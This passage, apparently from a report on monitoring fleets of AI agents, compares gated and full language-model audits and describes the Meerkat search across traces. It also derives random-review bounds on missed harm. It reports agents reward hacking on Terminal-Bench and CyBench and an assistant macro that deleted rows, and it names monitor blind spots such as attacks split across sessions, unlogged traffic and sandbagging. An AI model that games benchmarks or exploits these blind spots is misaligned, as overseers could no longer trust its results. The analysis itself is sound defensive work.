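- a Python call that wasn't on the gate's keyword list;
- a final report that no rule covered;
- two browser clicks, in two separate runs, which the benchmark had recorded as element numbers without the text of the button.

No rule could have judged those clicks from the record, except by sending every click for audit. In the other five runs, the language model received the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to flag the run.

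The full audit also gives the language model more chances to return suspicious verdicts than the tuned gate does. When Zhang and colleagues counted only malicious verdicts, recall was 61.7% for the full audit and 63.0% for the tuned gate, so the advantage of auditing everything disappeared. An operator who installs a gate may need to change the rule for combining verdicts, because a threshold of three suspicious verdicts is harder to reach when the language model reads two actions per session instead of eight.

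The recall figures depend partly on refusals. Claude's provider sometimes rejected a request because of harmful material in the trace, and the monitor counted each rejection as a detection. In one case, removing the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots prevented the refusal. Of the tuned monitor's 59 detections, 14 depended on refusals alone. If refusals were not counted, its recall could be as low as 55.6%, and the full audit's as low as 64.2%. Treating refusals as alarms worked well here because only one harmless run caused a refusal, but it would work badly for a company whose agents handle security research every day.

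Zhang and colleagues also simulated two teams of agents, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs for each. The gated monitor caught every attack, raised no false alarms and used 82–86% fewer tokens than auditing everything. But the harmless runs contained few sensitive actions, and the researchers want to add legitimate sensitive actions in future tests.

At the OpenAgentSafety rates, the tuned monitor would catch about 15 of the fleet's 20 harmful sessions and flag about 590 harmless ones a day. Each false alarm would terminate an agent that was doing its job. The company would need a stricter rule or another stage before it let such a monitor act on its own.

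### Harm spread over many sessions

A first stage that scores each session separately can discard sessions whose harm is visible only when they are read together. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues describe an attacker who asks in one session for a script that encrypts files and in another for a payment notice. Administrators and web designers make similar requests, but the script and the notice together make ransomware.

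Meerkat searches for groups of traces that jointly break a rule written in ordinary language. It first arranges the traces in a hierarchy of clusters, which places requests about encryption near each other and far from routine work. An agent then explores the clusters, compares suspicious traces and looks more closely where they seem to fit together. Finally, it gives a verdict on the whole collection and a score for each trace that estimates how likely the trace is to be part of a violation.

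In one set of tests, each collection contained the six parts of a single attack mixed with 20 or 100 times as many harmless traces. On the larger biology collections, a monitor that read one trace at a time had an average precision close to zero, while Meerkat reached 0.142 with the model Qwen3.5. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and a random ordering would score about 0.01 here. Meerkat did far better than chance, but most of the traces near the top of its ranking may still be harmless. It helped less with reward hacking, where a single trace often contains enough evidence.

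The search is also unreliable on hard cases. Stein and colleagues ran it ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort on a cyberattack hidden among 100 times as many harmless traces. It ranked the traces better than chance in one run out of ten at the lowest level and in five out of ten at the highest, which used about 13 times as many reasoning tokens. Runs tended to either clearly succeed or clearly fail. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there was no attack.

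Meerkat also found real cheating. The top entry on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command shell, had a reported pass rate of 81.8%. Meerkat searched 364 of its traces and found that the developers' software was giving the model answers through instruction files. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Meerkat found nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking as earlier audits had.

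A search like this needs the ordinary-looking sessions that a staged monitor filters out first, so the company has to keep the complete log and search it separately. The search also finds an attack only after it has happened. Stein and colleagues mention a large espionage campaign that got past Anthropic's safety filters and was discovered only through later monitoring. The log would also be much larger than their misuse collections, which held at most about 600 traces. The fleet produces 10,000 traces a day, and an attacker could spread the parts of an attack over several weeks.

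### Why misses are hard to count

The company can count the harmful sessions that its reviewers confirm. To calculate recall, it also needs the number that the monitor missed, which is unknown because nobody has read those sessions. Sixteen confirmed cases a day could mean that the monitor catches nearly all harmful sessions or only one in ten.

Independent reports provide a partial check on what a monitor misses. OpenAI said that its earlier monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, as well as others. This suggests that the monitor catches the failures employees notice, but those are probably also the easiest for it to catch.

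Users' reactions can reveal failures that nobody reports. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then ask whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant's code deleted entire rows, which became apparent only when the user complained. For very rare harm, however, doubling the odds doesn't narrow the search much, and the method works only if the user has something to react to. The employee in the invoice session had no reason to be annoyed, because the bill was paid and the message to Dana was sent.

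### Reviewing unflagged sessions at random

Random review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. The company draws sessions at random from those that the first stage passed, and people read them as carefully as they would read an alarm. If a share p of these sessions is harmful, the chance that n of them include no harmful one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When reviewers find none, the company can rule out any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

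p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The fleet's first stage passes 9,782 sessions a day. If people read 489 of them, or one in twenty, and find nothing harmful, p could still be as high as 0.6%. That would be about 60 misses a day, three times the number of harmful sessions the fleet actually has. If they read that many every day for 30 days and still find nothing harmful, n is 14,670 and the bound falls to about two misses a day.

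Reading 489 sessions a day at 15 minutes each takes 122 hours, more than twice as long as reading every alarm from the first stage. The table also gives the bound for smaller samples, assuming that reviewers never find a harmful session.

| Sessions read per day | Hours per day | Possible misses per day, after 1 day | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1,361 | 49 | 4 |
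| 100 | 25 | 289 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 489 | 122 | 60 | 2 | 0.2 |

If reviewers find harmful sessions, the estimated number of daily misses is the share of reviewed sessions that were harmful, multiplied by 9,782. Finding three in a month with the largest sample would suggest two misses a day, although the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4 to 6.

Sessions that the first stage flagged and the prompted reviewer dismissed need their own sample. On the assumptions above, about two of the roughly 182 dismissed each day are harmful, or about one in a hundred, compared with about one in 5,000 of the sessions that the first stage passed. An hour spent reviewing dismissed sessions would therefore uncover about 50 times as many misses as an hour spent on passed ones. But a company that reviewed only dismissed sessions would never find failures that the first stage can't detect, and new kinds of failure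 are most likely to be among them.

Random review is better at measuring misses than at stopping them. If two harmful sessions a day pass the first stage, a daily sample of 489 sessions will include one about every ten days, and a daily sample of 20 will include one about every eight months.

A language model could read far more of the unflagged sessions than people can. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, though, it would flag nearly 500 harmless sessions a day while looking for two harmful ones, and people would still have to read the sessions it flagged. The model used in the second stage would also tend to miss the same things again, so a different model with different instructions would be a better choice. People would still need to read a purely random sample to measure what both models miss.

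These bounds hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. If they recognise only half, the bound of two misses a day becomes four. The company can estimate that share by slipping known harmful sessions into the sample, but only for the kinds of harm it can plant. If reviewers can't tell skilful sandbagging from an honest poor attempt, they could read every session without learning how often sandbagging happens.

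The bounds also apply only to the period and traffic that the company sampled. A new model version on day 31 could change the miss rate. Reviewers can also sample only sessions that were recorded. OpenAI's earlier monitor left out up to 0.1% of internal coding traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups. In the fleet, 0.1% would be ten sessions a day, half the number of harmful sessions.
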